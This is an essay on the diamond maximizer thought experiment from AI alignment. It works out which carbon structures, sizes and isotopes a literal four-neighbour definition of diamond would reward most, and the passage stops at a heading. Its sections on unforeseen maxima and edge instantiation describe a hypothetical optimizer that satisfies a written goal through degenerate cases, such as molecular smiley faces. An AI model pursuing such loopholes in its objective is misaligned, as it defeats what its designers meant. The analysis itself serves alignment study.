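# Degenerate optima of a diamond maximizer: which carbon structures a written definition of diamond would reward most

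## The diamond maximizer and its written definition

A diamond maximizer is an imagined agent whose only goal is to create as much diamond as possible, where "diamond" means whatever fits a written definition. The idea comes from AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend. In *Diamond maximizer*, an article on the online encyclopedia Arbital, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015) posed the open problem of describing a program that, on a large enough physical computer, would create roughly as much diamond as any agent physically could. The problem sets no practical limit on computing power, and the agent acts in a world as complex as the real one.

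Diamond serves here as a simple substitute for human values, which are complicated. Yudkowsky judged that alignment remains extremely hard even without that complication. An early draft of the article explained that diamond was chosen over paperclips, the usual example of a pointless goal, because it is easier to define exactly. In a comment under the article, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, doubted that the diamond problem is much easier than the one people really care about. The main difficulty Yudkowsky had in mind was how an agent should carry a goal about carbon atoms over to a new theory of physics, a question that would arise even with a perfect definition of diamond.

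The definition, in other words, was supposed to be the easy part. Whether it is easy is largely a matter of chemistry.

### Carbon with four neighbours, carbon with three

A covalent bond forms when two atoms share a pair of electrons, one from each. According to the Open University's *4.3 Covalent structures and bonding*, the orbitals of the two atoms have to overlap precisely, so these bonds point in fixed directions, and covalent solids tend to be more open and less dense than metals. Two of carbon's six electrons fill its inner shell and take no part in bonding. The other four are available, and carbon almost always forms four bonds.

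In diamond, each of those bonds goes to a different carbon atom. Electron pairs repel one another, so the four neighbours sit as far apart as possible around the central atom. This puts them at the corners of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces, with an angle of about 109.5° between any two bonds. Each corner atom is the centre of another tetrahedron, and the pattern continues through the crystal, so the university chemistry text *3D and 2D Representations, Carbon* treats a diamond as one huge molecule. The arrangement repeats in cubes with edges of 0.3567 nanometres and eight atoms per cube. Jon Eggert, a scientist quoted by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL, 2024), thinks diamond is so hard mainly because this tetrahedral shape matches carbon's four outer electrons.

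Graphite, the material of pencil leads, is also carbon, but its atoms lie in flat sheets of hexagons, each atom bonded to three neighbours at angles of 120°. The sheets stack loosely and slide over one another. A single sheet is called graphene.

Each carbon atom in graphite uses three of its four outer electrons to bond with particular neighbours, while the fourth spreads out over the entire sheet, according to the University of Oxford's *10. Playing with a Full Deck*. The fourth electron contributes to bonding and lets graphite conduct electricity, but it does not attach the atom to a fourth carbon. A chemist can therefore say that each atom has four bonds and three neighbours, and the difference matters to anyone writing a definition of diamond.

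Graphite is the more stable of the two forms at the Earth's surface. Diamond forms under pressures of about 45,000 to 60,000 atmospheres and survives afterwards because its bonds are hard to break. It is also denser, at 3.5 times the density of water compared with 2.2 for graphite.

### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky first defines a carbon atom as any nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, held together by the strong force. Ordinary carbon-12 and radioactive carbon-14 therefore count equally.

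Under the four-neighbour rule, an atom is a counted atom if it is covalently bonded, by electrons, to exactly four other carbon atoms. Since carbon forms four bonds, a counted atom has none left for any other element. The carbon in methane fails because all four of its bonds go to hydrogen. Graphite fails because each of its atoms has only three carbon neighbours. A rule that required four bonds, rather than four neighbours, would arguably have included graphite.

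In the remaining clause, Yudkowsky turns the count into a score by adding up the "Minkowskian interval" that each carbon atom spends satisfying the rule. Physicists usually call this proper time, the time shown by a clock travelling with the atom. Moving clocks run slow, so two observers can disagree about how long a diamond lasted, but they will agree on the reading of a clock inside it. A diamond travelling at 87% of the speed of light would add only about half as much to the score per Earth year as one left on Earth.

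Yudkowsky gives all this in words. As a formula it reads:

U = Σᵢ ∫ Fᵢ(τ) dτ

In this published definition, i runs over every carbon atom in the history of the universe, τ is the proper time of atom i, and Fᵢ(τ) is 1 while that atom satisfies the four-neighbour rule and 0 otherwise.

The score's natural unit is the atom-second. The following estimate uses standard constants and does not come from a published source. A one-carat diamond weighs 0.2 grams. At 12.01 grams per mole and 6.022 × 10²³ atoms per mole, it contains about 1.0 × 10²² carbon atoms. Nearly all of them count towards the score, and the exceptions are at the surface. A year has 3.16 × 10⁷ seconds, so the diamond adds about 3.2 × 10²⁹ atom-seconds a year. If it burns after a thousand years, the score from those years still counts, because the formula applies to the whole history rather than the final state. An earlier draft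 scored an "outcome" instead.

A chemist's definition of diamond contains much more. IUPAC, the international body that standardizes chemical terms, defines it as a form of carbon with a cubic structure, a particular symmetry class and tetrahedral covalent bonds. IUPAC also gives the pressures at which diamond is stable and mentions a related hexagonal form, lonsdaleite, in a separate note. The published definition includes the bonding but not the crystal structure, and it doesn't mention symmetry, hardness, transparency or size.

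Yudkowsky also deliberately leaves open what "bound" means and how to treat a quantum system that is only partly in a bound state. The chemical literature does not settle these questions either. IUPAC's entry for *covalent bond* describes a region of relatively high electron density between nuclei, which arises at least partly from shared electrons and produces an attraction and a characteristic distance. No threshold separates a very weak bond from no bond. Yudkowsky holds that "any crisp definition will do" as long as its users are confident that it has no "unforeseen maximum", meaning a top score for something that people would not naturally call diamond.

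This condition should be tested on the whole definition. Yudkowsky attaches it to the meaning of "bound", but the other clauses have to meet it too. Even a precise account of bonding would help little if the structure that scored highest under the four-neighbour rule were something nobody would call diamond.

The Arbital article *unforeseen maximum* describes a designer who chooses a goal because the best way of meeting it, among the options the designer has thought of, looks good. An unforeseen maximum is an option the designer never considered that scores higher and is not good. The article's main example is a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its gains in compressing sensory data, expecting this to produce science and art. Yudkowsky, in the audience, suggested that the AI could get these gains more easily by building a device that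 encrypts long, regular strings of digits and then reveals the key, so that apparent noise suddenly becomes compressible. A designer's confidence that no such option exists is therefore weak evidence when it rests on the options that came to mind. A definition of diamond has to be checked against the structures carbon can actually form.

### Three or four

The published definition once had "exactly three" where it now has "exactly four". Malcolm Ocean, a reader, quoted the earlier wording in a comment, added a picture of the diamond structure, and asked whether the number should be four. A later copy of the article, *diamond maximizer*, preserves the reply: "Yep. Fixed, thanks." The fix took two edits. The first corrected the sentence about the amount of diamond but missed the one about utility, the quantity the agent would maximize, so the two sentences disagreed until the second edit.

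Under the three-neighbour version, an agent with N carbon atoms available for a time T, all at rest together, could earn at most N × T. To earn that much, every atom would need exactly three carbon neighbours at every moment. A large enough sheet of graphene comes as close to this maximum as one likes, because IUPAC describes its honeycomb as having three neighbours for each atom, and only the atoms at the edge have fewer. Graphite is a stack of such sheets and does equally well. Buckyballs reach the maximum exactly, because the sheet closes into a hollow cage with no edge.

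Atoms inside a diamond would have earned nothing. Only atoms at its surface, where some have lost a neighbour, could have scored. An agent with this goal would have had good reason to turn the world's diamonds into graphite, which is also the more stable form of carbon.

One wrong word made the definition exclude diamond itself. The mistake was easy to catch because any model of diamond shows each carbon atom bonded to four others, and because the structures wrongly rewarded were familiar. Any odd maxima of the corrected definition are likely to be harder to spot, because ordinary diamond satisfies it.

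### Smiley faces and the two kinds of degeneracy

Odd maxima can be expected with goals other than diamond, too. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that learn to recognize human happiness from faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic motivation of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough machine of this sort would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

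The argument holds even if the machine is neither malicious nor stupid. If the score is the number of smiling faces and the supply of matter is limited, halving the width of each face lets the same matter make eight times as many. The highest score therefore comes from making the smallest objects that still count as smiling faces, which have almost nothing to do with happy people. Yudkowsky's *Edge instantiation* names this tendency for the highest-scoring outcome of a goal to be an extreme case that the people who wrote the goal often did not have in mind. It credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the observation that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push unconstrained features, such as the size of the faces here, to extreme values.

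Yudkowsky recounts in the essay *Magical Categories* that Hibbard answered that a superintelligence would recognize expressions better than people do and would certainly not mistake a molecular picture for a smile. Yudkowsky replied that greater accuracy would not help, because the training examples leave open whether a molecular face counts as a smile. People exclude it because of what they want from the machine, which is not in the examples. Hibbard's objection has some force when a machine learns its goal from examples, since one can at least hope that it learns the right boundary. The objection does not apply to the published definition of diamond, because that definition is a formula. Whether a structure satisfies its four-neighbour rule does not depend on how well the machine recognizes diamond.

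Still, Yudkowsky had a reasonable argument that diamond might avoid edge instantiation. His account of the problem assumes that what people want is complex. If it were simple enough to write down completely, the most extreme strategy would also be the one they wanted. A planet's mass of diamond is an extreme outcome, but hardly a perverse one for someone who truly wants as much diamond as possible. The disagreement is then about whether the four-neighbour rule defines diamond completely or only describes something that the familiar examples of diamond have in common.

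A degenerate optimum is a structure that scores highest, or ties for highest, while being a strange or empty case of what the definition was meant to describe. "Degenerate" has two senses here. Physicists call states degenerate when they share the same energy, and an optimum is similarly degenerate when many different structures tie for the top score, as graphite and buckyballs did under the three-neighbour version. The definition then doesn't settle which of them to make, so the choice depends on which takes the fewest resources or is most convenient. Mathematicians use the word for limiting cases, such as a triangle whose three corners lie on one line. The molecular smiley face is degenerate in this second sense because it only just meets the description and lacks most of what the description was meant to capture.

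### What gets added up

"As much diamond as possible" can reasonably be turned into a number in several ways, depending on the counting rule, which is the choice of what to add up once something qualifies as diamond. Yudkowsky's published definition counts atoms, each weighted by its time. Other rules could count separate diamonds, atoms per unit volume, or the volume that diamond fills. These variants are close enough to Yudkowsky's rule that a careless author could write one while meaning another.

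The one-carat stone shows how quickly they diverge. The figures below are again calculated for a single moment in time. Diamond has eight atoms in a cube 0.3567 nanometres wide, or 1.76 × 10²³ atoms per cubic centimetre. The stone's 0.2 grams, at 3.52 grams per cubic centimetre, fill 0.057 cubic centimetres.

| Counting rule | One-carat diamond | Sawn in two | Squeezed to nine-tenths of its volume |
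|---|---|---|---|
| Counted atoms | 1.0 × 10²² | almost unchanged | unchanged |
| Separate diamonds | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Atoms per cubic centimetre | 1.76 × 10²³ | unchanged | 1.96 × 10²³ |
| Volume filled (cubic centimetres) | 0.057 | almost unchanged | 0.051 |

Sawing the stone in two doubles the score if the definition counts diamonds, but it loses a few points if the definition counts atoms, because some atoms at the new surfaces have lost a neighbour. Squeezing the stone raises the density score and lowers the volume score by about a tenth each. These are mild changes to a real gemstone, but an agent with vast computing power would raise its assigned score as far as physics allows, and different scores would lead it to different structures.

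Before anyone rewords the definition in response to a structure the maximizer reaches, it helps to know which clause admitted that structure and what the definition left unspecified. It also helps to ask whether the definition's author would accept the structure as diamond, since an unexpected answer is not always a bad one. Graphite qualified under the three-neighbour version because the number was wrong. That version left the arrangement of atoms beyond nearest neighbours unspecified, and the correction to "four" shows that the author did not accept graphite as diamond.

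## What the published definition rewards when taken literally

Under the published definition, every atom in ordinary cubic diamond except those at the surface earns the maximum score. The same is true of any other four-connected network, meaning any extended carbon structure in which every atom bonds to four others. Chemists have made a few of these other networks and predicted hundreds more.

### Hexagonal diamond and its relatives

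The closest relative of cubic diamond is hexagonal diamond, or lonsdaleite. Cubic diamond can be viewed as a stack of buckled honeycomb layers, each shifted slightly from the one below, in a pattern that repeats every three layers. In hexagonal diamond, the pattern repeats every two layers. Wan and Zhu, in *The mechanism, synthesis and properties of hexagonal diamond*, list the same bonding between nearest neighbours for both forms.

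For decades it was unclear whether hexagonal diamond existed as a distinct material. According to Scientific American's *Fresh claim of making elusive ‘hexagonal’ diamond is the strongest yet*, researchers predicted it in 1962, and in 1967 a team reported finding it in a meteorite from Arizona. Critics replied that the mineral was only cubic diamond with many defects, which scatters X-rays in nearly the same pattern as hexagonal diamond.

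Laboratory samples have since become larger and purer. *Nanocrystalline hexagonal diamond formed from glassy carbon* (Shiell, McCulloch and colleagues, 2016) reported tiny crystals of almost pure hexagonal diamond made at 400 °C and 100 gigapascals (GPa), about one million atmospheres. *General approach for synthesizing hexagonal diamond by heating post-graphite phases* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described a nearly pure form made from compressed graphite. *Direct synthesis of millimeter-sized hexagonal diamond from graphite* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported pieces large enough to see. A team led by the physicist Ho-kwang Mao published another synthesis the same year.

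In March 2026 a group led from Zhengzhou University in China reported millimetre-sized samples, made by squeezing graphite to 20 GPa at 1,300–1,900 °C. The research took five years, according to Zhengzhou University (2026). Oliver Tschauner, a crystallographer who reviewed the paper, said the paper shows the extra X-ray peaks needed to prove a hexagonal structure. One or two of those peaks were missing from the Mao team's data.

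The exact geometry of hexagonal diamond is still in dispute. Three of each atom's bonds lie within a buckled layer, and the fourth connects it to the next layer. *Vibrational spectroscopy identifies the bond asymmetry of hexagonal diamond* (Zhu, 2026) compares two recent analyses. The first makes the fourth bond 0.0055 nanometres shorter than the other three, and the second makes it 0.0183 nanometres longer. Zhu calculates that it should be only 0.0024 nanometres longer, and finds that neither published structure fits the vibrations measured in the paper's own sample. The dispute doesn't affect the score, since each version gives every atom four carbon neighbours.

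The two stacking patterns can also mix. Cui, Sheng and colleagues (2013), in *Superstructures of Cubic and Hexagonal Diamonds*, described a family of these mixed crystals, with two distinct crystals that repeat every six layers, three that repeat every seven, and more for longer repeats. The repeat can be any length, so there is no limit to the number of different crystals that tie with cubic diamond.

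### Hundreds of other networks

Many other networks have rings of different sizes. Diamond's smallest rings have six atoms, but W-carbon alternates rings of five and seven, and Z-carbon alternates rings of four and eight. Chemists proposed both as candidates for the superhard, transparent carbon that forms under pressure without heating (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025, *3D carbon crystals*).

Ju, Bu and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Investigation of an All-sp3 Hybridized Superstable Carbon Allotrope*, found a network called T20 carbon using a program that treats atoms as points and bonds as lines between them. They searched for repeating units of 20 atoms in which every atom has four neighbours, a condition very close to the four-neighbour rule. The program also returned many less symmetrical networks, which they set aside.

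The Samara Carbon Allotrope Database (SACADA) collects three-dimensional carbon structures of this kind, most of them known only from calculations. The Russian research centre SCTMS built the database and launched it in 2016 with about 300 entries. It had 524 in January 2023, according to *Prediction of Novel Ultrahard Phases in the B–C–N System from First Principles*, and 1,661 in February 2024, according to Zhang and colleagues. One project at Samara Polytech and a Chinese university predicted 224 new forms with lattice energies close to diamond's.

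SACADA's total of 1,661 includes structures whose atoms have only two or three neighbours, so fewer than that tie with diamond, but the number is still in the hundreds. *Extracting Crystal Chemistry from Amorphous Carbon Structures* describes a 2017 search for only four-connected networks, which found 197.

Some structures that satisfy the four-neighbour rule would look nothing like diamond. K6-carbon, a predicted network built from triangles of atoms, would be a ductile metal less dense than graphite. It qualifies because the rule covers only each atom's immediate neighbours, not anything farther away, such as ring sizes, the order of the layers or whether the pattern repeats. The very light T-carbon and the very dense BC8 qualify for the same reason.

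Tetrahedral amorphous carbon, a disordered solid with no repeating pattern, would tie with diamond if every atom had four neighbours. In realistic versions, most atoms do, but not all. *Molecular augmented dynamics* (2025) reports simulations in which 91.3% of the atoms had four neighbours when the model was steered towards experimental data, and 73.4% did in the control run. The remaining atoms had three neighbours and would score nothing.

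### Cost decides among equals

These networks all score the same, so an agent would choose among them by the resources needed to make each one. Those resources include the energy stored in the finished crystal, measured in electronvolts (eV) per atom. For scale, separating diamond into single atoms takes 7.37 eV per atom. Each atom has four bonds and shares each one with a neighbour, so there are two bonds per atom, and breaking each takes about 3.7 eV.

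Cubic diamond has the lowest energy of the four-connected networks compared here. The table also includes two networks from Matar (2025), *Novel high symmetry super-hard C48 and C32 allotropes*, and two from *Network topological model of reconstructive solid-state transformations*. The calculations use different methods, so small differences between sources mean little.

| Network | Energy above cubic diamond (eV per atom) | Calculated by |
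|---|---|---|
| Mixed stacking, six-layer repeat | 0.007 | Zhu |
| Mixed stacking, four-layer repeat | 0.011 | Zhu |
| Hexagonal diamond | 0.028 | Zhu |
| T20 carbon | 0.137 | Ju and colleagues |
| M-carbon | 0.16 | Cui and colleagues |
| Two networks derived from graphite | about 0.4 | *Network topological model of reconstructive solid-state transformations* |
| C32 | 0.58 | Matar |
| BC8 | 0.68 | Ju and colleagues |
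| C48 | 0.71 | Matar |

These are small amounts of energy. A one-carat stone has about 10²² atoms. Stacking them hexagonally instead of cubically would store an extra 44 joules, roughly enough to warm a teaspoon of water by two degrees. The same atoms in the BC8 structure would store about 1,100 joules more than in cubic diamond.

Turning graphite into the finished crystal takes more energy because bonds have to rearrange, which creates an energy barrier. For graphite at 15 GPa, Cui and colleagues calculated a barrier of 0.226 eV for cubic diamond, 0.241 to 0.280 eV for the mixed stackings, and 0.309 eV for hexagonal diamond.

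Cubic diamond also needs less pressure than most of its rivals. It becomes more stable than graphite at about 2.45 GPa, according to *Severe plastic deformations, mechanochemistry, and microstructure evolution under high pressure* (2025). In *Novel superhard sp3-carbon allotropes with odd and even ring topologies* (2018), Selli, Baburin and colleagues predicted four other networks and calculated that one could form from graphite at about 9 GPa, while the other three need 19.7 GPa or more.

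Stability alone does not make the conversion fast. Early experiments described in *A Review of Binderless Polycrystalline Diamonds* converted at most 60% of the graphite directly into diamond, using pressures of 12 to 15 GPa and temperatures up to 3,500 °C for a few microseconds at a time. Metal catalysts allowed conversion under much milder conditions.

Twisting graphite while compressing it may take even fewer resources. *Severe plastic deformations* reports that shearing produced hexagonal diamond at 0.4 GPa and cubic diamond at 0.7 GPa. The hexagonal form changed back afterwards, while the cubic form remained. An agent would therefore do better to use the higher pressure, assuming the result can be reproduced on a large scale.

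An agent that needed diamond quickly could use shock waves. *Nanosecond formation of diamond and lonsdaleite by shock compression of graphite* reports that diamond formed within nanoseconds at pressures from 50 GPa upwards. Hexagonal diamond appeared only above 170 GPa, and only from one type of graphite. On present evidence, the cubic network is usually the easiest four-connected network to make, so an agent with no preference between cubic and hexagonal diamond would mostly make ordinary cubic diamond.

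A slower process can score more than a faster one if the faster one's product is imperfect. Suppose one process makes amorphous carbon with 91.3% of its atoms counted, and a slower one makes a perfect crystal. Over a period T, the slower process scores more if its extra delay is less than about 8.7% of T. An agent planning for a billion years should therefore accept up to about 87 million years of extra delay to get the crystal. If both processes make perfect networks, any extra delay lowers the score.

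### Atoms at the surface

The tie is exact only for atoms deep inside a network, because those at the surface lack a carbon neighbour. Covering them with hydrogen would stabilise the surface but not raise the score.

The loss is easy to work out for an octahedron, a common shape for natural diamonds. The calculations from here on use standard constants, and none of the resulting scores or sizes comes from a published source. Crystallographers label the octahedron's faces (111). On such a face there are 4/(√3a²) atoms with a missing neighbour per unit area, where a is the 0.3567-nanometre width of diamond's repeating cube. That is about 18 per square nanometre. An octahedron with edge L has a surface area of 2√3L² and a volume of √2L³/3, and each unit of volume contains 8/a³ atoms. Dividing the surface atoms by the total gives:

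fraction lost = (3/√2) × a/L ≈ 0.76 nm / L

A crystal with 5-nanometre edges loses 15% of its possible score, while one with 1-millimetre edges loses less than one part in a million.

Shape has a smaller effect. A cube cut along the (100) planes leaves a fraction 1.5 × a/L of its atoms uncounted, where L is now the edge of the cube. It has about 9% fewer uncounted atoms than an octahedron of the same volume.

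Because surface atoms score nothing, the agent has a reason to make large diamonds. Dividing a diamond into pieces of the same shape, each half as wide, doubles the fraction of atoms that score nothing. The molecular smiley faces described earlier, by contrast, became smaller because each one scored a point regardless of size. Most people would also want a diamond maker to prefer large diamonds.

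### Carbon-12

If an agent has a fixed stock of carbon atoms, their isotopes don't affect the count, although a pattern of isotopes could also store information. Isotopes matter for the count once the agent has used up the available carbon and makes more from other elements.

Carbon-12 is the best isotope to use because it is the lightest stable one. Nuclear reactions can rearrange protons and neutrons (nucleons), but no known reaction changes their total number, so a lighter isotope yields more atoms. Twelve million nucleons can make 1,000,000 atoms of carbon-12, 923,000 of carbon-13 or 857,000 of carbon-14. Carbon-11 would give 1,091,000, but half of it decays into boron every 20 minutes.

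Natural carbon is already about 99% carbon-12. Removing the extra neutron from every carbon-13 atom and making new carbon from those neutrons would increase the total by only 0.09%, and the resulting diamond would look ordinary.

### The best size for a diamond

Clocks run slower in a gravitational field, so atoms inside a massive diamond accumulate less proper time than atoms in a small one far from other matter. A larger diamond has a smaller share of its atoms at the surface but loses more proper time to gravity, so the best size is intermediate.

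Consider a cold, isolated sphere of radius R that does not rotate and has diamond's normal density ρ of 3.52 grams per cubic centimetre throughout. If its surface loses as many atoms per unit area as a (111) face, the fraction lost is 0.31 nm/R. The fraction of time lost to gravity, averaged over every atom in the sphere, is (6/5)GM/(Rc²), where G is the gravitational constant, M the mass and c the speed of light. Writing the mass in terms of density turns this into 1.6πGρR²/c². The total loss is:

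loss(R) = A/R + BR², with A = 3.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ m and B = 1.31 × 10⁻²³ m⁻²

The total loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, at R³ = A/(2B). This gives a radius of 22.7 kilometres and a total loss of 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁴. Such a body would have a mass of 1.7 × 10¹⁷ kilograms, and the Earth's mass would be enough for about 34 million of them.

| Radius | Lost at the surface | Lost to gravity | Average loss per atom in a billion years |
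|---|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.3 × 10⁻²³ | 113 days |
| 1 kilometre | 3.1 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2.7 hours |
| 22.7 kilometres | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 11 minutes |
| 1,000 kilometres | 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.8 days |

A real sphere would expose a mixture of crystal faces, so the surface term could be off by about 20%. The best radius depends on the cube root of that term, so it would change by only about 7%.

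The preference for this size is very weak. Over a billion years, an atom in a body of the best size accumulates about two and a half hours more than an atom in a one-kilometre body. If gathering the material for the larger body took longer than that, the agent would do better with the smaller one.

Location has a much stronger effect than size. An object circling the Sun at the Earth's distance loses about 1.5 parts in 10⁸ of its time to the Sun's gravity and its own orbital speed, or 15 years in every billion. This is about 700,000 times the loss at the ideal size. An agent trying to save minutes would first have to move its diamonds into empty space, away from stars and from one another.

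At this level of precision, the networks no longer tie, because atoms in a crystal vibrate even at absolute zero and moving clocks run slow. Cubic diamond's main vibration, at 1,332 waves per centimetre, corresponds to an energy of 0.165 eV. If this is the upper limit for all three directions of motion, an atom has at most 0.124 eV of kinetic energy at absolute zero. Its rest energy, mc², is 11.2 billion eV, so vibration slows its clock by at most 1.1 parts in 10¹¹.

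That is hundreds of times the loss due to size. A softer network whose atoms vibrated 3% more slowly would gain about 3 parts in 10¹³ over cubic diamond, or three hours per atom in a billion years. Taken literally, the definition therefore rewards softer lattices slightly more, provided they last just as long.

### How long diamond lasts

Any difference in lifetime could easily outweigh a few hours per billion years. Diamond is metastable at low pressure, which means it lasts only because turning into graphite usually requires breaking many bonds, as *Diamond-to-graphite transformation under hypersonic impact* (2026) describes.

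A rough estimate shows how slow this is at room temperature. Suppose a surface atom needs only enough energy to break one bond, about 3.7 eV, and gets a chance each time it vibrates, 4 × 10¹³ times a second. Multiplying the vibration rate by exp(−E/kT), the chance that heat supplies an energy E at temperature T, implies an average wait of about 10⁴¹ years at 300 kelvin and less than a tenth of a second at 1,500 kelvin. Real diamond lasts much longer than that because more than one bond has to break, but the comparison explains why an agent would keep its diamonds cold.

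How a diamond is made also affects how long it lasts. According to *Thermal Conductivity of Diamond Composites*, (111) planes turn into graphite faster than others, and bits of metal trapped in synthetic diamonds can start the change from the inside. Cubes cut along (100) planes would therefore last longer, in addition to their advantage in the surface count. Metal catalysts save money at the start, but the metal they leave behind might later turn some of the diamond into graphite.

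Cooling cannot stop the change completely. In *Time Without End* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson estimated that even at absolute zero no solid can keep its shape or chemical structure for much longer than about 10⁶⁵ years. At that temperature, atoms still occasionally pass through energy barriers they lack the energy to climb, an effect called quantum tunnelling. The estimate depends exponentially on the barrier, so the true figure for diamond could differ by many powers of ten. It also assumes that protons are stable. If protons decay much sooner, the carbon will disappear first, whatever the size of the diamonds.

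An agent with a long enough horizon would benefit from keeping its diamond under pressure. Above about 2.45 GPa, diamond is more stable than graphite, so tunnelling atoms would tend to settle back into diamond. A large enough body produces this pressure at its centre through its own weight. The central pressure of a uniform sphere is (2/3)πGρ²R², which reaches 2.45 GPa at a radius of 1,190 kilometres. Colder carbon needs somewhat less pressure, which would bring the required radius closer to 1,000 kilometres.

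At that radius, only the very centre is under enough pressure to keep diamond stable. Pressure falls towards the surface, and diamond is stable in a fraction (1 − R₀²/R²)^(3/2) of the volume, where R₀ is the threshold radius of 1,190 kilometres. This fraction is 52% for a radius of 2,000 kilometres, 77% for 3,000 and 92% for 5,000. The outer layers would eventually become graphite, but their weight would still press on the core. These figures do not account for the compression of the diamond or the slightly different pressure under a graphite crust.

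Such a body outscores small ones only if the horizon is long enough. Suppose that unprotected atoms drop out at random, with an average lifetime of 10⁶⁵ years. Over a horizon of T years, much shorter than that lifetime, small bodies lose a fraction T/(2 × 10⁶⁵) of their score to decay. A large body avoids this loss in its core but loses more to gravity. As the horizon lengthens, the first large body to match the score of small ones has a radius of about 1,900 kilometres, at a horizon of about 2 × 10⁵⁵ years.

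The best size therefore jumps at that horizon. Up to that point it stays near 23 kilometres, because a body of a few hundred kilometres would have the disadvantages of its gravity without any protection. Beyond it, the best bodies are larger than Pluto, and they grow as the horizon lengthens until the pressure at the centre becomes too high for carbon to keep four neighbours. That limit depends on the densest lattices.

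Fine diamond dust may be an alternative. According to *Mechanical Milling*, it is well established that diamond particles 3 to 5 nanometres across are more stable than graphite. By the formula above, spheres of that size lose 12 to 21% of their atoms at the surface, but the rest might last indefinitely. On these figures, widely separated dust would score higher than any planet with a radius below about 3,100 kilometres, and perhaps below 4,100. The real losses would be higher because the particles' outer shell is partly graphite-like. The particles would also have to stay apart, since many particles could still reach a lower energy by merging into graphite.

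An agent that remained active could more simply repair its diamonds by periodically pressing any graphite back into diamond, which would take very little energy compared with moving planets. Giant bodies and dust make sense only if the agent expects to run out of usable energy long before its diamonds decay.

The proper-time clause produces the preferred radius of 23 kilometres, and summing over unlimited time produces the planets. Yudkowsky specified neither a size nor a time horizon. Someone who wanted as much diamond as possible might be surprised to receive it as millions of small asteroids, but would have little reason to reject them. The asteroids would be mostly cubic diamond, which is usually the network that takes the fewest resources to make and has the least energy to lose. If some of it were hexagonal, the Zhengzhou samples suggest that it would be stiffer than ordinary diamond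 and slightly harder. The same person could fairly complain about K6-carbon, since few people would accept a ductile metal as diamond, but an agent following the definition would gain at most a few hours per billion years by making it.

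## The smallest clusters that still count as diamond

The published definition favours large diamonds because it counts atoms and excludes those at a surface. A slight rewording from "as much diamond as possible" to "as many diamonds as possible" would change what is counted from atoms to separate objects. An agent following the reworded goal would make each object as small as it could, so the best radius would fall from 23 kilometres to that of a molecule with five carbon atoms.

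In this variant, a diamond is any group of atoms held together by covalent bonds that includes at least one counted atom, and the agent scores one point per diamond. The variant could still multiply points by time, as the published definition does, but the figures below are for a single moment. Unless a source is named, the scores and totals are again new calculations from molecular formulas and standard constants.

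### Five carbons make a gas

A counted atom needs four carbon neighbours, so a diamond must have at least five carbons. Neopentane, C₅H₁₂, meets this minimum. Its central carbon is bonded to four others, each of which is also bonded to three hydrogens. Neopentane boils at 9.5 °C and is a colourless, flammable gas at room temperature.

Neopentane's five carbons have the same tetrahedral arrangement as an atom inside a diamond and its four neighbours, but the molecule has no other carbons.

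Chemists call the middle atom a quaternary carbon, meaning a carbon atom bonded to four other carbons. Yudkowsky's four-neighbour rule is nearly a textbook definition of that term. Many fuels and rubbers contain quaternary carbons, and chemists don't take them as a sign of diamond.

### Scoring pieces of the lattice

Diamondoids are hydrocarbons whose carbon skeletons are fragments of the diamond lattice, with hydrogen on the outside. The smallest is adamantane, C₁₀H₁₆, a single cage of the lattice. Diamantane has two cages and triamantane has three. All three are odourless, slightly sticky powders that look like rock salt, according to Stanford University's *A better way to build diamonds*.

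These molecules contain only single bonds, so any bond that a carbon doesn't use for another carbon goes to hydrogen. A carbon with two hydrogens (a CH₂ group) has two carbon neighbours, and a carbon with one (a CH group) has three. Only a carbon with no hydrogen is a counted atom. The numbers of atoms are therefore:

hydrogens = CH + 2 × CH₂

carbons = CH + CH₂ + counted atoms

Subtracting the second line from the first gives:

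counted atoms = CH₂ − (hydrogens − carbons)

*A new method for the synthesis of diamantane by hydroisomerization of binor-S* gives the general formula C₄ₙ₊₆H₄ₙ₊₁₂ for all the lower diamondoids. Each has six more hydrogens than carbons, so it has six fewer counted atoms than CH₂ groups.

Adamantane has four CH groups at the corners of a tetrahedron and six CH₂ groups, one along each edge. Another cage can grow on any of the four faces. It adds four carbons, one CH and three CH₂, and bonds to the three CH₂ groups around that face, each of which loses a hydrogen. Each edge borders two faces, so an edge carbon loses both hydrogens and becomes a counted atom only when both faces carry a new cage. One added cage therefore produces no counted atoms, two produce one, three produce three, and four produce six.

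| Molecule | Formula | CH₂ groups | CH groups | Counted atoms | Share of carbons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neopentane | C₅H₁₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| Adamantane | C₁₀H₁₆ | 6 | 4 | 0 of 10 | 0% |
| Diamantane | C₁₄H₂₀ | 6 | 8 | 0 of 14 | 0% |
| Triamantane | C₁₈H₂₄ | 7 | 10 | 1 of 18 | 5.6% |
| Isotetramantane | C₂₂H₂₈ | 9 | 10 | 3 of 22 | 13.6% |
| Tetrahedral pentamantane | C₂₆H₃₂ | 12 | 8 | 6 of 26 | 23% |
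| Cyclohexamantane | C₂₆H₃₀ | 6 | 18 | 2 of 26 | 7.7% |

Neopentane's other four carbons are CH₃ groups. Cyclohexamantane doesn't fit the general formula because its six cages form a ring around one carbon–carbon bond. Only the two atoms of that bond count, so it scores a third as much as tetrahedral pentamantane, which has the same number of carbons.

In *Facile diamond synthesis from lower diamondoids*, Park, Abate and colleagues (2020) single out triamantane among the three smallest diamondoids for its quaternary carbon. This supports the choice of where the score first rises above zero.

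Even under the published definition, which counts atoms, these results are odd. Carbon made into neopentane scores a fifth of what it could score in a large diamond, while carbon made into adamantane, a complete cage of the diamond lattice, scores zero. Neopentane, a gas, scores higher per carbon atom than every lattice fragment in the table except tetrahedral pentamantane, which scores three percentage points more. This ranking does no practical harm while the agent counts atoms, because a large crystal scores higher than all of them.

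### One gram of carbon

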